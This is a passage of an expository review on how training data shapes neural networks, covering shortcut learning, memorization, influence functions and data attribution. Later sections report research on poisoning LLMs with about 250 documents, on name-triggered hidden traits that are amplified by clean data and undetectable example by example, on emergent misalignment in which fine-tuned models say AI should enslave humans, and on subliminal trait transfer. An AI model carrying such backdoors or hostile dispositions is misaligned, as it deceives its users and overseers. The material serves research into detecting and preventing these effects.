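Hermann and colleagues trained each kind of network ten times on 3,200 examples. When both features had a predictivity of 90 percent, the networks favored the more amplified one. They were also biased toward the shortcut when its predictivity was only 85 percent and its amplification was 64 times that of the core feature. Hermann and colleagues describe this as preferring the less predictive feature, but a network can have a positive bias and still rely substantially on the core feature. The optimal classifier's reliance in this setting works out to about −0.67. An example network in the paper had a bias of 0.53. A bias of that size would raise the reliance here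 to −0.14, giving the shortcut almost as much influence as the core feature when it should have far less.

With the data held fixed at these values, adding layers increased the bias. Applying a nonlinear operation after each layer's sums, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, also increased it. Networks without one are *linear*, meaning their output is a weighted sum of the inputs, and they were relatively unbiased. A single hidden layer with ReLU was enough to produce a bias. The bias also grew when the core feature was nested more deeply than the shortcut.

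Amplifying a feature makes a model learn it faster. In a linear model, feature *i* adds u_i z_i to the output, where u_i = α_i v_i, α_i is the feature's amplification, and v_i is the weight that training adjusts. Gradient descent changes v_i in proportion to α_i, so it changes u_i in proportion to α_i². A shortcut amplified 64 times therefore starts to affect the output about 4,000 times as fast as an equally predictive core feature. In a linear model this advantage is temporary, because these data have one best pair of weights and training eventually approaches it.

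### Why ReLU makes a difference

To explain the difference between linear and ReLU networks, Hermann and colleagues analyzed networks with one extremely wide hidden layer. Training such a network is nearly equivalent to a simpler method, in which each training example pulls the output for other inputs toward its own label. The pull is stronger for inputs that are more similar to the example, as measured by a formula called the network's *neural tangent kernel*. The kernel determines a set of basic patterns, called eigenfunctions, and the trained network's output is a weighted sum of them.

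For the two-feature data, a linear network has only one pattern. Amplifying a feature slightly more changes the weight on that pattern, which scales the whole output by one factor without changing its shape. A ReLU network has two patterns, one flat and one curved. Amplifying a feature changes the proportions in which they combine, which changes the output's shape. The shape responds more to the feature with the larger product αμ. If two features are equally predictive, the more amplified one always has the larger product. If their predictivities are 85 and 90 percent, the less predictive feature has the larger product once its amplification exceeds about 1.24 times the other's (1.28/1.04).

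The proof establishes the direction of the bias but gives little information about its size. The two features' effects on the shape first differ at the ninth derivative, which suggests a subtle effect near the starting point. Hermann and colleagues also assumed that the examples of each class lie close together, and they replaced the exact ReLU kernel with a quadratic approximation. The much larger biases in their experiments therefore support the same tendency but do not test the formula.

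The assumption about closeness turns out to matter. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, found that even linear networks have a bias when the examples in each group are spread out. They assumed unlimited data in normally distributed groups, with squared error as the loss. Let π be a group's share of the data, m the distance of its center from zero, and s the average variance within groups. If the groups' centers lie at right angles to one another, the pattern that points toward a group has the eigenvalue

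λ = s + πm²

and the remaining error on that pattern shrinks in proportion to e^(−ηλt) as training time t passes. The network therefore learns the patterns of large groups first. After training, the pattern's weight in the output has the size

πm / (s + πm²)

Suppose that the shortcut works in two groups, each making up 45 percent of the data, and fails in two others, each making up 5 percent. Let m be 1 for all four. If the groups are tight, with s = 0.01, the network learns the large groups' patterns nearly eight times as fast as the small groups', but the final weights are similar, at 0.98 for the large groups and 0.83 for the small ones. If the groups are spread out, with s = 1, the final weights are 0.31 and 0.05, so even after training, the patterns of the groups where the shortcut works have more than six times the influence of the others.

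In these formulas, a network's reliance on the shortcut depends on m and s as well as on a group's share. Two datasets with identical shares can therefore produce networks that rely on the shortcut to very different degrees.

### A proof for a network that learns its own features

Kernel arguments treat the network's measure of similarity between inputs as fixed, but real networks change it as they train. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, proved a result without that simplification. Each input is a list of *d* numbers, all +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they are equal, a rule called exclusive-or (XOR). The third number is the shortcut, which differs from the label in a share of examples now denoted λ. The remaining numbers are noise. The intended rule is always right, so the data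 favor it over the shortcut.

The third number correlates with the label on its own, so training moves the network's weights on it in a consistent direction from the start. Neither the first number nor the second correlates with the label on its own, so their weights start to grow usefully only when a neuron in the hidden layer responds to a helpful combination of the two. Both features then grow exponentially at similar rates, but the shortcut gets an initial boost that is larger by a factor of about √d. The network soon classifies every example in which the shortcut works with high confidence. Those examples then stop changing the weights, as in gradient starvation, and the intended rule hardly grows.

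LaBonte and Muthukumar theoretically analyze the network after about as many training steps as it would need to learn XOR without the shortcut. At that point, it classifies almost every example correctly when the shortcut gives the right answer, but almost every example incorrectly when the shortcut gives the wrong one. The network receives fresh random examples at every step, so an unrepresentative sample cannot be the cause of these errors.

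The theorem applies to a network with one hidden layer trained with very large batches, and only in the limit as *d* goes to infinity. It also requires the share λ to shrink toward zero faster than 1/log *d*. The shortcut is almost perfect in that limit, so the result is less surprising than it first sounds. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves that a kernel model also learns the shortcut first if the shortcut is both common and strong.

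Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) reach a partly opposite conclusion in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*. They argue that gradient descent on the whole training set at once favors the shortcut, while small random batches favor the core feature. In their experiments with colored digits, smaller batches reduced the shortcut bias. The two theories conflict less than they seem to, because the batches in the XOR proof are so large that their randomness nearly averages out. Li and colleagues also assume that the network already contains a separate part for each feature, whereas in the XOR model the part for the intended rule barely develops.

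### When does a network give up a shortcut?

If the shortcut fails in a fixed share of examples, the network in the XOR model can recover. LaBonte and Muthukumar analyzed this case only for a single idealized neuron. The shortcut's weight grows until the examples in which it fails push back as hard as the others push forward. From then on, the intended feature grows at the rate

2λ(1 − λ) ln((1 − λ)/λ)

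This is 0.40 when the shortcut fails in 10 percent of examples, 0.09 when it fails in 1 percent, and 0.014 when it fails in 0.1 percent. In simulations with *d* = 100, some networks did learn XOR when λ was large enough, but they also kept the shortcut. Some neurons responded to the intended feature and others to the shortcut.

The number of examples also matters. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, compare learning to sending someone the labels of N examples in as few bits as possible. The sender first describes a rule and then corrects its mistakes, for a total of

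bits to describe the rule + N × bits per label given the rule

A simple rule takes fewer bits to describe than a complicated but more accurate one, but it needs more bits to correct its errors. The corrections grow with the number of labels, N, so the complicated rule eventually takes fewer bits in total. The switch should come when N equals the extra bits needed to describe the complicated rule divided by the bits it saves per label.

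Suppose that, in the photographs of cows and camels, the ground predicts the label correctly 95 percent of the time and the animal's body does so 99 percent of the time. Encoding each label then takes 0.286 bits using the ground and 0.081 bits using the body. If describing the body takes 20,000 bits more than describing the ground, the body gives the shorter total description only above about 97,000 photographs. With 10,000 photographs, the ground gives the shorter description, although it is less reliable. If the ground were right only 80 percent of the time, the body would give the shorter description above about 31,000 photographs.

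Marty and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits, where the task was to tell small digits from large ones. The digit's color was an easy shortcut. A small pattern at the edge of the picture was a very reliable clue, but only for a network that memorized many such patterns. More data of the same kind first moved the networks from color to the digit's shape, which was the intended rule. In the experiments with edge patterns, still more data moved them from shape to the patterns. Across all settings, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976.

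This strongly supports the theory on this task, but the theory assumes that the competing rules use entirely separate features. The trained networks changed gradually and used mixtures of features near the switching point.

Truong and Truong (2026), in *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning*, argue that weight decay, a common technique that shrinks all parameters slightly at each step, gradually weakens shortcuts because they need large parameters. The argument is shaky, because another passage of the paper assumes that shortcuts need smaller parameters, and the delay they predicted did not appear on CIFAR-10. Their measurements are more useful. They gave each CIFAR-10 class its own border color and tested the networks on pictures without borders. Accuracy was 78.2 percent when the color matched the class in half of the training pictures, 58.5 percent when it matched in 95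 percent, and 10.2 percent, about the level of guessing, when it always matched.

### Do the results hold for natural images?

Two hidden numbers and an XOR rule are much simpler than photographs, and the proofs concern networks far simpler than those in use, so Hermann and colleagues moved toward real pictures in steps. They first trained ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, on images of a circle and a square, with the color of each shape carrying one of the two features. The network favored the larger shape when both colors were equally predictive. When the shortcut shape was four times as large as the core one, the network was biased toward the shortcut even when it was less predictive.

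The researchers then used Waterbirds, a benchmark of bird photographs pasted onto pictures of land or water. They fixed the bird's predictivity at 99 percent and varied the background's. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on birds with mismatched backgrounds fell sharply, much more than an optimal classifier's would have. Without changing either feature's predictivity, the researchers could raise accuracy on these images by enlarging the bird, removing patches of the background or removing the background's color.

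This is the best evidence that availability matters outside the toy datasets, because the researchers changed it directly, although they used composite pictures with one known shortcut. A similar test on unaltered celebrity portraits gave similar results. The task was to predict whether annotators had called a face attractive, and the extra feature was whether the person was smiling. The researchers did not manipulate availability as much in that dataset, so the results are clearer evidence of excessive reliance than of its cause.

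A network that relies on the background to classify birds may still have learned something about the birds themselves. In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) looked for the layers responsible for this kind of reliance. They divided each network into six blocks and trained some blocks on data with a shortcut and the others on data without it. They then compared the results to measure how much accuracy the network lost when each part learned from the shortcut data. They repeated this for four image network designs and three datasets, mostly starting from networks already trained on ImageNet.

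In the milder version of the Waterbirds experiment, the background matched the bird in roughly 97 percent of training pictures. ResNet-18 misclassified 8.5 percent of test pictures with unrelated backgrounds, compared with 2.1 percent when the training backgrounds had been unrelated too. Several blocks contributed to such losses. The earlier and middle blocks mostly picked up the shortcut, and the last ones mostly stopped using the core feature. In versions where the shortcut was almost always present, training only the last block on data without the shortcut eliminated 67 to 88 percent of the accuracy loss. The earlier blocks had therefore preserved much of the information about the core feature, but the last block had learned to give it little weight.

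The layers that picked up the shortcut varied with the dataset and the network's design, so locating a shortcut requires examining the particular network as well as the pictures. Early layers picked up a faint digit in the corner of a picture, while late layers picked up the link between gender and hair color in celebrity portraits.

### Why a description of the data cannot contain availability

Developers could include some of these properties in their description of a dataset. For instance, they could record how much of each picture the background fills and how well the background predicts the label. This would warn them about likely shortcuts. But linear and ReLU networks trained on the same examples had different biases, as did shallow and deep ones. A dataset statistic is the same for all these networks, so it cannot measure the bias of each one.

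The training method also affects the result. In the experiment by Burgert and colleagues, the standard ResNet-50 kept 28 percent of its accuracy when they shuffled small squares of the photographs. The same architecture trained with a modern recipe kept 62 percent. The modern recipe includes stronger regularization, longer training and more varied alterations of the training pictures, so the comparison does not show which change helped.

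To measure availability in real datasets, Lim and colleagues therefore start from the network. They take a batch of examples and compute the matrix K, which records how much a training step on each example would change the output for every other. For a list of labels **g**, such as "water" and "land" coded as +1 and −1, they define

availability = **g**ᵀK**g** / (‖**g**‖² ‖K‖)

where ‖**g**‖ and ‖K‖ measure the overall sizes of the list and the matrix. The value is high if examples with the same label help the network learn one another. Changing the network changes K, even if the pictures and labels stay the same.

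The researchers applied this measure to a pretrained ResNet-18, using 500 training pictures from Waterbirds and 500 from the celebrity portraits. In both datasets, the labels based on a shortcut had higher availability than the true labels. The researchers had picked the shortcut labels by inspecting the network's predictions, which partly accounts for this result. A cleaner test used handwritten digits with a small patch in the corner as the shortcut. Enlarging the patch from one pixel to seven by seven pixels raised its availability. The measure can miss a weaker shortcut when a stronger one is present.

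Marty and colleagues also need the network to estimate how many bits a rule takes. They train it on data in which only one feature is informative and add up its excess loss on new examples until it has learned the rule. The rule takes few bits if this particular network learns it from few examples. They suggest that pretraining reduces the number of bits the intended rule takes. If so, the same 10,000 photographs could teach a new network to rely on the ground and a pretrained one to rely on the animal's body.

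## Does an example's effect match its share of the data?

In a survey, anyone can work out how much each respondent counts without looking at the other answers. The weighted average is

Σwᵢyᵢ / Σwᵢ

so if respondent *i* changes an answer from 0 to 1, the estimate rises by wᵢ/Σwᵢ, which is that respondent's share of the total weight. With 10,000 equally weighted respondents, it rises by 0.01 percentage points, whatever the other 9,999 people answered.

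The average loss in training also gives each of 10,000 photographs a weight of 1/10,000. But a photograph's effect on the finished network can differ from that weight because, as in gradient starvation, how far an example moves the parameters depends on what the network has already learned from the others. If the effect matched the weight, developers could ignore any kind of photograph that occurs only once, a fixed group of examples would lose influence as the dataset grew, and adding ordinary examples would always dilute the effect of unusual ones. Experiments have contradicted each of these predictions in at least some settings.

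### Rare examples and the long tail

Many datasets have a *long tail*: a few kinds of example are common and many are rare. In photographs of birds, for instance, most combinations of species, angle, distance and background are rare. A random sample from such a dataset will contain some kinds exactly once. In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Feldman (2019) assumes that a learner can't label a kind reliably until it has seen at least one example of it.

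Suppose a training set of 10,000 photographs contains one camel in snow and one camel painted blue for a festival. In the population, camels in snow make up one photograph in 10,000 and blue camels one in 10 million. If learning the label of one example is enough to classify every photograph of its kind correctly, learning the camel in snow raises accuracy by 0.01 percentage points, and learning the blue camel raises it by a thousandth of that. But each appears once in the training set, so the learner has no way to identify the more useful example and has to learn both to get the larger gain.

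The benefit of one such example is tiny, but there may be thousands of them. Feldman calculates the total for 50,000 kinds and 50,000 training examples, where the *i*-th most common kind has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17 percent of the training examples are then the only one of their kind. If α is a kind's frequency in the population, the average frequency of the kinds behind these single examples is

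τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)^(n−1)] / E[α(1 − α)^(n−1)]

where E is the average over kinds. This comes to about 0.47/n. A learner that ignored the single examples and guessed among ten classes would get nine tenths of these kinds wrong, and would lose about 0.17 × 0.9 × 0.47, or 7 percentage points of accuracy. Even the best possible learner would have an error of about 15 percent, because some kinds are missing from the sample altogether.

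An example that is the only one of its kind therefore has, on average, about half the effect its 1/n share would suggest, which is close to what a survey researcher would expect. Common examples depart further from that expectation. In this model, once a learner has seen one cow on grass, another 3,000 add nothing, although each has the same weight in the average loss. Real networks do gain from repeated examples, but the model explains why most of the benefit could come from a minority of the data. The argument depends on the long tail, because if few kinds have a frequency near 1/n, ignoring the single examples barely increases the error.

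### Measuring memorization

Feldman defines how strongly a network *memorizes* the label of example *i* as

P(correct on *i*, trained with *i*) − P(correct on *i*, trained without *i*)

where the probabilities cover the randomness of training. This is the example's leave-one-out effect on itself. It is near zero for an ordinary cow, which the network would label correctly anyway, and near one for a cow that an annotator labeled "camel".

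Directly measuring the effect of each of 50,000 training pictures would take millions of training runs. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) instead trained each network on a random 70 percent of the training pictures. They trained 2,000 networks on ImageNet and 4,000 on CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 classes. For any picture, they could then compare the networks that had trained on it with the roughly 30 percent that had not. The same comparison shows how much a training picture helps with any particular test picture.

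About 32 percent of the ImageNet training pictures had a memorization value of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number of random pictures lowered it by 2.6. The difference looks modest partly because about a third of the random pictures also had memorization values of at least 0.3.

Feldman and Zhang then looked for pairs of a memorized training picture and a test picture in which including the first in training made the network at least 15 percentage points more likely to classify the second correctly. They found 1,641 such pairs in ImageNet, involving 2.92 percent of the test pictures. Most of these test pictures depended this strongly on only one training picture.

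The training pictures in CIFAR-100's 1,015 pairs made up at most 2 percent of the training set. Removing them lowered accuracy from 76.06 to 73.52 percent. Removing a random 30 percent of the training set lowered it only to 72.3 percent. Almost all of the loss from removing the paired pictures was on the 888 test pictures in the pairs, where accuracy dropped from 72.14 to 45.38 percent.

This is strong evidence that a few examples can matter far more than their share, but the test sets overstate how much those examples would help with new photographs. The largest effects almost always came from near-duplicates, or pictures from the same series, that were split between the training and test sets. More than 80 percent of the effects were smaller, and in those cases the training and test pictures mostly showed similar scenes from different sources. Even then, a training example helped only with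 the few test pictures that resembled it. A network that memorizes one camel in snow may recognize similar camels in snow and still classify all other animals by the ground they stand on.

The theory also predicts that preventing memorization will lower accuracy. *Differential privacy* is a family of training methods that limit how much any single example can change the model, which comes close to enforcing the survey rule. Feldman cites experiments by Nicolas Papernot and colleagues in which differential privacy lowered accuracy from 92.8 to 82.7 percent on photographs of house numbers, but only from 99.2 to 98 percent on handwritten digits. The handwritten digits vary less, so the result fits the theory. But these methods also add random noise, which could lower accuracy even without a long tail.

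*An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) was the first to test the theory on language tasks. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a review, reports support for the theory in both images and text, but casts doubt on whether the mathematical results carry over to typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorizing rare examples can also help with inputs that don't closely resemble them, because a network may combine rare features it memorized separately. For instance, a network that has memorized one camel in snow and one white cow might do better on a white camel in snow.

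### Share or number?

A fixed number of documents can be enough to change a model's behavior even when they make up a much smaller share of the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that about 250 documents were enough to implant a behavior in language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much other text as the smallest.

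In a survey average, the same 250 answers would have lost about 95 percent of their influence. But pollsters also estimate results for small groups, such as farmers, and the accuracy of those estimates depends on how many farmers answered, not on their share of the sample. Rolf and colleagues' formula for a group's error also includes the number of examples from that group. A behavior that appears only in one situation resembles an estimate for one group, so this result fits survey methodology if we compare it with a group estimate instead of an overall average.

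### Clean examples that strengthen odd ones

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) report several training experiments in which adding ordinary examples increased the influence of a fixed set of unusual ones. In a survey, adding ordinary answers would normally reduce the influence of the unusual ones on the average. The researchers named the effect after homeopathy, a pseudoscience whose practitioners believe that diluting a remedy makes it stronger.

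One experiment builds on a 2025 finding by Jan Betley and colleagues. They fine-tuned OpenAI's language model GPT-4.1 to answer requests for a bird species with one of 208 obsolete names from John James Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838). The model then took on a 19th-century *persona*, a consistent character that also appeared in answers unrelated to birds. The effect was much weaker in models whose parameters are public.

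Clarke and colleagues used two such models, Qwen3-8B and the smaller Gemma-3-4b-it. They put the name Michael in front of each request that was answered with an old bird name, such as "Arctic Yager". In the clean examples, James or Alice made the same requests, and the answers were names from Audubon's book that are still in use, such as "Prothonotary Warbler". They then asked the fine-tuned models general questions, such as how many states the US has, and another language model judged whether the answers sounded as if they came from the 19th century.

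Trained on only 600 old-name examples, Qwen3-8B gave 19th-century answers to Michael 8.1 percent of the time. After the researchers added 20,000 clean examples, it did so 71.9 percent of the time, although the old-name examples made up less than 3 percent of the training set. Gemma-3-4b-it reached 77.3 percent. Both models rarely gave such answers to James or Alice.

The extra training steps that come with a larger training set don't explain the increase. When Clarke and colleagues trained Gemma-3-4b-it on the same total number of examples for the same number of steps, but included only 100 old names, the rate was 7.7 percent. The rate also depended on the kind of clean example. In another set of runs with Qwen3-8B, it was 77.5 percent when the clean examples gave modern names for the same birds, and about 40 percent when they named other birds. Clean examples consisting of general instructions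 and answers had no detectable effect.

The judge was lenient, so the percentages are probably too high. When a person checked 220 answers from Gemma-3-4b-it that the judge had counted, only 55.5 percent showed a coherent 19th-century persona. Many of the others contained archaic fragments, but these too appeared only in answers to Michael, so the comparison between names is more reliable than the exact rates.

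Clarke and colleagues found the same pattern in a small classifier of handwritten digits. The odd examples were 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch in one corner, all labeled 7. The training set also included correctly labeled pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9 without the patch. When the researchers added the patch to new pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the network classified 9.8 percent of them as 7.

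Adding 9,000 correctly labeled pictures of 0 to 4 without the patch raised the rate to 60.5 percent. When the same number of pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9 were added instead, the rate fell to 6.2 percent. This is the cleaner of the two experiments because every run had the same number of training steps and no judge was needed.

The network could fit the original training set by connecting the label 7 with either the patch or the shapes of the digits 0 to 4. The added pictures showed those shapes with their correct labels, which left the patch as the explanation.

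### A regression model of the effect

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with *ridge regression*, which fits a weighted sum to the data while penalizing large weights. In the bird example, let t be the part of the 19th-century style that the model attributes to the task of naming birds, and g the part that it attributes to the name Michael. There are n_p odd examples, which contain both the task and the name and show the full style, counted as 1. There are n_c clean examples, which contain only the task and show none of the style. If the clean requests are otherwise identical to the odd ones, the model minimizes

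n_p(1 − t − g)² + n_c t² + a t² + c g²

The first two terms are the errors on the odd and clean examples, and the last two are the penalties. The constant a is much smaller than c because the task fills most of each example, while the name is a single word. A stronger feature needs a smaller weight to have the same effect. This resembles availability in the experiments of Hermann and colleagues, where networks favored the more amplified of two equally predictive features.

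Setting the derivatives to zero gives

n_p(1 − t − g) = (a + n_c)t = cg

Without clean examples, t is c/a times as large as g, so the model attributes nearly all of the style to the task. That has no effect on a question about the US states, which contains Michael's name but no request for a bird. The clean examples make a large t costly, because it would produce old-fashioned answers to James and Alice as well, and this moves the style over to g. Solving for g gives the share of the style that appears when Michael asks about something else:

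L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q n_c))

The factor q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the odd ones, from 0 for unrelated data to 1 for the same requests without the name. In an illustrative case, a = 50, c = 1,500, n_p = 5,000 and q = 1.

| Clean examples added | c/n_p | c/(a + q n_c) | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 30 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 0.3 | 1.43 | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
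| 100,000 | 0.3 | 0.015 | 0.76 |

Clarke and colleagues chose a and c for illustration, so the formula reproduces the shape of the experimental curves but does not predict their heights. The formula also explains why unrelated clean data did not help in the bird experiment, since q = 0 leaves L at 0.03. With only 500 odd examples, L never exceeds 0.25, however many clean ones the researchers add.

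In a survey, each response affects the average in proportion to its share of the sample. This rule fails for a network because the network learns which features of an example predict its label, rather than computing an average. Regression behaves similarly, since the weight on one variable often depends on whether the data separate it from another.

The formula fails to explain several results. It predicts an L of about 0.03 when all the examples are odd, however many there are. But in a similar experiment where the trait was answering in German, Gemma-3-4b-it learned the trait from 50,000 or more odd examples without any clean ones. The formula also leaves out the effect of batches. With only 500 odd examples, Qwen3-8B learned the German trait less well once there were enough clean examples that batches contained fewer than one odd example on average. Nor does the formula explain why Gemma-3-4b-it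 never learned the trait under plain gradient descent but did learn it under a common variant that adjusts the step size for each parameter.

Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned only two small language models, on data they had constructed themselves. They also cite earlier studies in which clean data had no effect on an unwanted behavior or weakened it. Their experiments show that clean examples can strengthen the effect of odd ones, but not how often this happens in ordinary training sets.

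### Effects beyond the subject of the examples

The old bird names changed a model's answers about immigration as well as birds, whereas a survey question about birds provides no estimate of opinions on immigration. The best-studied case of this kind is *emergent misalignment*, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. On a set of selected questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 percent of the time, such as that AI should enslave humans, while the original model never did. The rate was about 50 percent for the more capable GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models.

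Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example for teaching. The answers in the two insecure-code datasets were identical, so nobody could have predicted the difference from the answers alone. Betley and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on the intention the answers imply. A malicious assistant would write insecure code that nobody asked for, and a model can fit such data by becoming more like that assistant in general. They also found the effect in a model that had never been trained to act as an assistant, so the effect does not require that training.

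Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) extend this explanation in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, arguing that fine-tuning changes a lasting disposition, which they call character, that affects answers on every subject. A collection of separate mistakes would not explain why the bad behavior is so coherent. They tested this mainly by training on answers written to display a particular character, so their results show that a model can pick up a character and carry it into other subjects, but are weaker evidence about what happens when the data contain only insecure code.

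If the character explanation is right, how far a behavior spreads should depend on how the model already connects different situations. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) supports this. It trained a model on examples of certain behaviors while the model played a role, such as a competitor. In some runs, the model had first learned to continue 8,000 ordinary web texts in that role just as it would without the role. Although these texts had nothing to do with the behaviors, training on them first made the behaviors spread much further beyond the role. For exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, a measure of how strongly the behavior stayed confined to the role fell from 34.6 to 2.0 points.

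Researchers can partly predict the spread once they have trained some models. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five language models on unsafe advice in one field, such as medicine, and tested them in others, such as home repairs. Let p_in be the rate of unsafe answers in the training field and p_out the rate in another. Across models and training settings, the rates lay close to

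Φ⁻¹(p_out) = α + βΦ⁻¹(p_in)

where Φ is again the cumulative distribution of the standard normal. With α = −1 and β = 0.5, for example, a model that gives unsafe answers to 84 percent of medical questions would do so for 31 percent of questions about home repairs.

Each pair of fields has its own α and β, which researchers have to estimate from trained models. When Mukherjee and colleagues predicted the rates of a model they had left out of the estimate, the median R² (the share of the variation that the line accounts for) was 0.67 for unsafe advice and 0.94 for excessive flattery. One model's unsafe behavior spread from extreme sports to medicine much less than the other models' did. Updating only the last few layers of a network made β smaller for unsafe advice, so how far behavior spreads from the same examples can depend on which parameters training adjusts.

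Other studies make the size of the effect look less certain. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced emergent misalignment but found it highly sensitive to superficial properties of the data. When they controlled for the length of the answers, they also lost most of the apparent quick recovery that earlier research had attributed to a little good data. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compared eight models and thirteen datasets and found that two models with the same overall rate of misaligned answers can misbehave in different ways. The effect also varies by question, and Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, could partly predict which questions would get misaligned answers from the network's internal response to them before fine-tuning.

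### Traits passed on through lists of numbers

In *subliminal learning*, a model picks up a trait from training examples that have no apparent connection with it. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) instructed a teacher model to prefer owls and then had it continue lists of numbers. They kept only correctly formatted numbers and fine-tuned a student model on the lists. The student then named the owl as its favorite animal more than 60 percent of the time, up from 12 percent before fine-tuning. Lists from a teacher without the instruction did not have this effect.

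A student learned the teacher's preference from the lists only if it started from the same base model as the teacher, or one that closely matched it. A model that received the lists in its prompt instead of training on them did not pick up the preference. So the lists did not carry the preference as a code that any reader could decipher.

Cloud and colleagues prove a theorem that explains why the starting point matters. Suppose that teacher and student both start from the parameters θ₀, and that a small training step moves the teacher to θ₀ + Δ. For any input, the teacher's output changes by about JΔ, where the matrix J contains the rates at which the outputs change with each parameter. If the student now learns to imitate the teacher's output under squared error, its first step is proportional to JᵀJΔ. The overlap between this step and the teacher's is

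Δ · JᵀJΔ = ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

so the student moves toward the teacher, or at worst sideways, even if the input has nothing to do with what the teacher learned. A student with different starting parameters has a different J, and the overlap can then be negative.

The theorem covers only one small training step and does not give the size of the effect. It also assumes that the teacher acquired its trait through training, whereas the owl teacher got its trait from an instruction. Cloud and colleagues tested the idea more directly on small digit classifiers. A student trained on random noise to match extra teacher outputs unrelated to digits still learned to recognize digits well if it started from the same parameters as the teacher. According to Nature Asia, the researchers consider the mechanism unclear and note that a favorite animal is a very simple trait. In public models such as Qwen and Gemma,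 the preference for some animals did not transfer, for unknown reasons.

Clarke and colleagues' experiment with German used lists of this kind. A teacher model instructed to answer in German continued 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. Qwen3-8B never answered in German after training on these lists alone, even when trained for as many steps as the largest mixture required. When the researchers added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users, Qwen3-8B answered Michael in German 72 percent of the time and everyone else in English. No example in either training set contained a German word, so someone checking each example on its own would have found nothing to remove.

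## How do attribution methods trace a behavior to training examples?

*Data attribution* methods start from a model's behavior, such as Qwen3-8B's answers to Michael in German, and estimate how much each training example contributed to it. Most of them aim at the *leave-one-out effect*, the change in the behavior when someone retrains the model without one example. If φ is a number that describes the behavior, such as the probability that a network labels a certain photograph "camel", then

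leave-one-out effect of example *i* = φ(trained without *i*) − φ(trained on everything)

Feldman's measure of memorization makes the same comparison for the example's own label, with the sign reversed. Measuring the effect of each of 10,000 photographs would take 10,000 extra training runs. *Influence functions* approximate these effects without retraining. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought them into deep learning from robust statistics, which studies how much unusual observations can distort an estimate.

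### Reweighting one example

The numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 and 30 have a mean of 10. Without the 30 the mean is 5, so the leave-one-out effect of the 30 is −5. An influence function estimates this from a much smaller change. The mean is the value θ that minimizes the average of the losses (θ − y)²/2. If we add a little extra weight ε to the loss for the 30, the minimum moves to

θ(ε) = (10 + 30ε) / (1 + ε)

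At ε = 0, this value rises at a rate of 20 per unit of weight. Each number started with a weight of 1/5, so removing the 30 means setting ε to −1/5, and a straight-line prediction gives −1/5 × 20 = −4. The true change is −5 because removing a number also reduces the total weight, which the straight-line prediction does not account for. With *n* numbers, the prediction is (n − 1)/n times the true effect, so with 10,000 numbers it would be 0.01 percent too small.

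The same steps work for a model with many parameters. Let R(θ) be the average training loss and L(z, θ) the loss on example *z*. The gradient ∇R lists the slope of R with respect to each parameter, and every slope is zero at the lowest point, θ̂. The *Hessian*, H, is a table of how fast each slope changes as each parameter changes. It describes the curvature of R, and the loss rises more steeply away from θ̂ in directions where the curvature is higher.

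Now add weight ε to example *z*, and let Δ be the distance that the lowest point moves. At the new lowest point the slopes must again cancel:

∇R(θ̂ + Δ) + ε∇L(z, θ̂ + Δ) = 0

For a small move, the first term is about HΔ, because the slope was zero at θ̂ and changes at the rate H. The second is about ε∇L(z, θ̂). Solving for Δ gives

Δ ≈ −εH⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂)

where H⁻¹ is the inverse of the Hessian, which undoes multiplication by H. Removing the example again means setting ε to −1/n. The behavior φ then changes by its own gradient times Δ, so

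leave-one-out effect ≈ (1/n) ∇φ(θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

For the mean, φ is θ itself, so its gradient is 1. The Hessian is also 1, and the gradient of the loss for the 30 is 10 − 30 = −20. The formula gives −20/5 = −4, as before.

The factor 1/n is the example's share of the data, and the other factors can make its effect differ from that share. An example has a large gradient if the model fits it badly. The Hessian includes the contributions of all the other examples, which Koh and Liang describe as their "resistance" to the removal. If thousands of photographs constrain the parameters in some direction, the curvature there is high and removing one photograph changes the parameters little in that direction. If a photograph of a camel in snow is almost the only one that constrains a direction, the curvature is low and H⁻¹ makes the photograph's influence large.

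Koh and Liang tested the formula on logistic regression trained with 55,000 handwritten digits. For the 500 most influential digits, the predicted changes in the loss on a misclassified test digit closely matched the actual changes after retraining.

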